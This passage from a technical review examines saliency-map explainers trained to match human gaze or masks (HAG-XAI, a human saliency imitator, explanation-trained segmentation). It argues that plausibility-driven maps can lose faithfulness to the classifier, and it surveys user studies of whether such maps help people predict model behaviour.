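Some accurate networks had low alignment, and some well-aligned ones were inaccurate. Alignment was also unrelated to how well a network's features worked on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, after training on one example per class. Those pictures usually contain one object and little background, so relying on the background may do less harm there than on other photographs.

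## What happens when the explanation itself is trained to match people?

An explainer can be trained on human data to produce saliency maps for a classifier that stays unchanged. Any gain in plausibility then comes from the explainer alone, and the maps may become either more or less faithful to the classifier.

### Eight numbers learned from human gaze

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models*, built an explainer of this kind called HAG-XAI (XAI stands for explainable AI). Like Grad-CAM, it uses the feature maps $A^k$ of a late convolutional layer and the gradients of the network's output with respect to them. Grad-CAM averages each gradient map into a single weight, whereas HAG-XAI keeps the gradient at every position:

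$$S=G_2*\sum_m\mu\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\Big(G_1*\varphi_1\Big(\frac{\partial y_m}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big)\odot\varphi_2(A^k)\Big)\Big)$$

Here $y_m$ is the score of the $m$-th object that the network found, and a classifier has only one such score. $G_1$ and $G_2$ are blurs, the first applied to the gradients and the second to the finished map. The function $\mu$, which only object detectors need, divides each object's map by its total, so that a distant car counts as much as a nearby truck. Each $\varphi$ rescales positive and negative values separately:

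$$\varphi(\theta)=a^{+}\max(\theta,0)+a^{-}\min(\theta,0)$$

The explainer learns eight numbers: two scales for each $\varphi$, and a width and a strength for each blur. Training adjusts them to raise the correlation between the final map and a human gaze map and to reduce the squared difference between the two.

Suppose a feature map has the value 1 at some position and the gradient there is −0.4, so more of that feature would lower the score. With $a^-=0$ for the gradient, the position adds nothing to the map, but with $a^-=-1$ it adds 0.4, as if the feature supported the answer. Training turned negative gradients positive in both of the detectors that Liu and colleagues tested. They take this as a sign that evidence against an answer is also part of its explanation. They may be right, but a reader of the map can't tell evidence for the answer from evidence against it.

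The human data for classifiers came from people viewing 144 ImageNet photographs of 18 kinds of object. An eye tracker recorded their gaze while they named the object as quickly as possible or typed an explanation of its label as if for a young child. For object detectors, 49 people searched 160 driving scenes for cars, trucks and buses. Another 27 people searched a test set of 160 different scenes.

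With the two classifiers, HAG-XAI maps correlated better with human gaze than Grad-CAM maps did, and the correlation exceeded 0.7 for gaze from the explanation task. But the HAG-XAI maps scored slightly worse on most deletion and insertion tests. With the two detectors, the correlation also exceeded 0.7, and insertion scores improved. Deletion scores improved for YOLOv5s but not for Faster R-CNN, whose fragmented maps may distort that test.

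In the journal version, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) add that users trusted the new maps more in both cases, even though the maps for classifiers had become less faithful.

### Why the two tasks differed

Liu and colleagues also ran the deletion and insertion tests on the human gaze maps, treating them as explanations of the networks. The gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM maps for classifiers. For detectors, they were more faithful than existing saliency methods in most comparisons, even though the viewers knew nothing about the networks. We would therefore expect moving a map towards human gaze to make it less faithful for a classifier and more faithful for a detector, and this is what happened.

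The researchers infer that people and detectors use similar features and that existing saliency methods fail to show this. A simpler explanation is that both have to find the cars. A detector reports where each car is, so its output must depend heavily on the pixels there, and people searching for cars look at cars. People and detectors can therefore agree on the location while using different features of the car. By contrast, a classifier only has to name the picture's category, which it can sometimes do from the background.

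It is also unclear how much the human data contributed beyond a suitable amount of blur. The table shows what happened to the YOLOv5s maps when the researchers left out parts of the method. Higher is better in every column, because this study's deletion score records how far the network's confidence drops:

| Parts of HAG-XAI in use | Correlation with gaze | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
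| None | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.448 |
| Blurs | 0.668 | 0.081 | 0.561 |
| Blurs, rescaling and normalisation | 0.691 | 0.084 | 0.566 |

The blurs alone produced over 90% of the improvement on all three measures. For Faster R-CNN, they gave a slightly better insertion score than the full method (0.132 against 0.129). A researcher might have found an equally good blur without an eye tracker, by choosing the width with the best insertion score. A map made by filling in the detector's own boxes would be another useful comparison, since it contains no human data either.

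The learned settings carried over to 5,000 photographs from COCO, where HAG-XAI had an insertion score of 0.133, compared with 0.109 for Grad-CAM. But a map's resemblance to human gaze was a poor predictor of its faithfulness. Before any training on gaze, the correlation between resemblance and faithfulness across pictures was 0.09 on one detector and 0.18 on the other when faithfulness was measured by insertion, and essentially zero when it was measured by deletion.

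### Predicting human maps without new annotators

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *HSI*, trained a network called the human saliency imitator to predict the human maps. Given a photograph and a label, it estimates where people would look while explaining that label. Researchers can use its output in place of a human map for any labelled photograph, which lets them score explanation methods without recruiting anyone.

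The training data came from 62 people who typed explanations for 160 photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. Two data scientists rated the explanations. People who looked around the picture more widely tended to get better ratings (a correlation of 0.48), so the researchers kept only the gaze of the 47 people who did this. The resulting maps reflect both where people look and what these two raters considered a good explanation.

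Because 160 photographs is a small training set, Yang and colleagues first trained the imitator on SALICON, whose viewers had looked at pictures freely. To create maps for a particular label, they kept only the fixations inside that object's outline, so the imitator first learned that attention to a label stays on the object. They then trained it on the 160 photographs, and its maps reached an average correlation of 0.88 with human maps for held-out pictures.

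A version that ignored the label did almost as well, at 0.875. In pictures with one prominent object, predicting where people look while explaining the label is apparently much the same as finding that object. The held-out pictures also showed the same 20 kinds of object as the training pictures, so the result provides little evidence about other categories.

Yang and colleagues then used the imitator to score three explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each category. RISE had the smallest average difference from the predicted human maps (0.44), followed by Grad-CAM (0.70) and guided backpropagation (0.89). The researchers ranked RISE first on this basis but did not test whether any method's maps were faithful to the classifier.

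This kind of scoring can easily become circular. An explainer trained on human gaze should score well against an imitator trained on similar gaze, regardless of what the classifier relied on. This is a real risk here because the two projects share researchers and use the same 18 ImageNet categories. Liu and colleagues also suggest using HAG-XAI as an imitator for object detection. Its maps come from a particular detector's activations and gradients, so explanations of other detectors could score higher or lower depending on how much those detectors resemble that one.

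Testing an explanation method trained to match human maps on unfamiliar categories, with maps made by new people, would show whether it still predicts human gaze. Its score would not measure how faithful its explanations are to the model.

### Explanations that become segmentations

In *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2024) trained saliency maps to label every pixel. This training also changes the classifier, because it shares its weights with the procedure that produces the maps. They used the form of LRP equivalent to multiplying gradient by input.

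The backward calculation is written out as extra layers. The first half of the combined network classifies the picture, and the second half runs the same filters in reverse to produce a map for each class. The result resembles a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, except that the second half of a U-Net has its own weights.

Each pixel gets the label of the class whose map is highest there. Training combines the usual segmentation loss, which compares these labels with human masks, and the usual classification loss. The table gives the average IoU across classes on PASCAL VOC, using a ResNet-50 for the first half:

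| Training pictures with masks | U-Net | Trained saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 39.8% |
| 100 | 43.4% | 50.3% |
| 500 | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| 1,464 | 60.1% | 61.5% |

The maps were better segmentations than the U-Net's, especially when masks were scarce. The classification F1 score hardly changed, from 81.6% before this training to between 80.8% and 82.2% after training with 100 or more masks. By contrast, Rao and colleagues had usually lost some accuracy when they improved localisation.

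Yu and colleagues think the two losses work together because the values in a class's map add up to that class's score, if bias terms are ignored. If a picture contains no bird, the segmentation loss lowers the "bird" map at every pixel. This lowers the "bird" score, which also reduces the classification loss.

The trained map is still formally an explanation, since the network computes it with the same formula as before. The link to the classifier also helps segmentation. Each ReLU unit in the first half of the network either passes its input on or blocks it, and the second half copies this pattern. Replacing the copied pattern with ordinary ReLU units cut the IoU from 39.8% to 29.5% with 20 masks.

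But a correct segmentation doesn't show that the class score comes from the object. Suppose a bird covers 1,000 pixels and a lake covers 3,000. The "bird" map is 10 at each bird pixel and 5 at each lake pixel, while the "background" map is 0 on the bird and 10 on the lake. Every pixel gets the right label, but the lake contributes 15,000 to the "bird" score, or 60% of it, and the bird contributes 10,000.

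The "background" map is even less of an explanation. The classification loss gives the background class no weight, so its map doesn't explain any decision the classifier has learned to make. When segmenting new pictures, Yu and colleagues also discard the class scores and use only the maps.

The paper concludes that a classifier can learn to concentrate its relevance on objects without losing accuracy, but the segmentation results support this only for the maps. The F1 score could have stayed the same because the classifier switched to equally good evidence on the object, or because it still relies on the background. Gradient penalties have the same limitation, since a small gradient on the background doesn't prove that the classifier ignores it. Until someone tests the classifier on changed backgrounds, it is safer to treat the maps as a second output that shares the classifier's weights.

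### The best-scoring explainer can ignore the model

Let $h(x)$ be the human map for a picture $x$, and let $E(x,f)$ be the explainer's map for a model $f$. An explainer trained only for human agreement solves

$$\min_E\;\mathbb E_x\big[d\big(E(x,f),h(x)\big)\big]$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two maps. The target $h(x)$ doesn't depend on $f$. The best possible solution is therefore $E(x,f)=h(x)$, which draws the tern whether the classifier used the tern or the lake. A method that always highlights the main object was a hypothetical rival in the comparison of scoring methods, but here it is close to what training rewards.

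The human saliency imitator shows that such an explainer is feasible, since it closely matches human maps without access to the classifier it is supposed to help evaluate. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticizes alignment scores on similar grounds, because they compare explanations with prior knowledge that is independent of the model. Explanation maps can also change while a model's predictions stay the same, so checking that predictions are unchanged does not guard against this problem.

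*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that whoever gives an explanation has an incentive to make it plausible, since people also use explanations to justify themselves and persuade others. It concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. The problem also arises when language models explain their own answers. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), these models learn to give coherent and helpful responses, which can make them seem more interpretable than they are.

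One answer is to restrict the explainer. HAG-XAI learns only eight numbers, too few to store the shape of a tern, so it has to build its maps from the network's own activations and gradients. But activations may outline an object even when the object has little effect on the network's answer. For YOLOv5s and the classifiers, training also widened the blur on the gradients, which makes the map depend more on where the network responds and less on where a change would affect the output. Another constraint requires a map's values to add up to the class score, but this fixes only their total.

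The loss could also include a deletion or insertion term, so that highlighting pixels the classifier doesn't need does little to reduce it. This would tie the map to the classifier's behaviour, though altering the images can introduce artefacts.

A direct test is to train the explainer on human maps for a classifier known to rely on the lake, and check whether its maps still highlight the lake. The model randomisation test would detect an explainer that ignores the classifier completely. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* provides artificial tasks in which researchers know and control the model's reasoning. Existing saliency methods showed significant limitations even on these fairly simple tasks.

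### Do convincing maps help people predict a model?

If people learn something true about a classifier from a saliency map, they should be better able to predict what the classifier will do. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this with 64 people in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each of 14 photographs, participants saw 12 similar examples with the classifier's results, then predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in the new photograph. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the examples.

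People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, a small gain over the 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), and their confidence didn't change. The classifier reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly or not, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants couldn't have known this, but it shows how little they had learned about the classifier.

Participants had particular trouble predicting the classifier's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted 47% of the false detections and 37% of the missed animals. They seem to have assumed that the classifier's output would usually match what they saw in the image. Saliency maps did change what participants noticed. With maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were things a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps. The maps may therefore have drawn attention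 away from properties such as lighting and contrast, which have no single location.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a no-map comparison, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect on at least one measure or condition, and 30% found some harm. The most consistent benefit was in detecting biases. Maps can help people discover that a classifier uses the background, but they did little to explain why one confused two similar species of fox, because they highlighted much the same areas for both.

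Müller also describes an experiment that comes close to testing an explainer that ignores the model. People who saw highlights computed from the picture alone were worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw no highlights. In another study, well-placed maps led people to agree with predictions whether or not the predictions were correct. How closely a map matched the regions people select also generally failed to predict how useful the map would be.

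People's opinions of a map are not a reliable guide either. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation in a study with 166 people. Participants' trust and satisfaction didn't differ between the methods, but Grad-CAM helped them understand the classifier the most. Guided backpropagation scored best on mathematical measures, although its maps of ordinary photographs may hardly depend on what the network has learned.

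*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes an experiment in which 50 people used saliency maps from two methods to judge whether a network relied on a picture or on its caption. In one example, they considered the caption more important, although the network relied more on the picture. Whenever one method led people to the right answer, the other did not.

*Human-Centered Evaluation of XAI Methods* (Dawoud, Samek and colleagues, 2023) found that three explanation methods highlighted very different regions but helped people understand and categorise pictures almost equally well. This shows that different parts of a picture can be informative to people, but not which of those parts the classifier used.

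A saliency map may be most useful when it shows that a classifier relied on the wrong part of an image. *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* reports an experiment in which 501 people used advice from an AI system to decide whether to pick mushrooms. Pictures of similar examples improved their decisions more than Grad-CAM maps did, and explanations of every kind seemed particularly effective when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong classification. Training an explainer to match people could remove that reason. If a classifier calls a poisonous mushroom edible because of the moss beside it, a map that highlights the moss would warn people, but an explainer trained to match them might highlight the cap instead and make the mistake look sensible.
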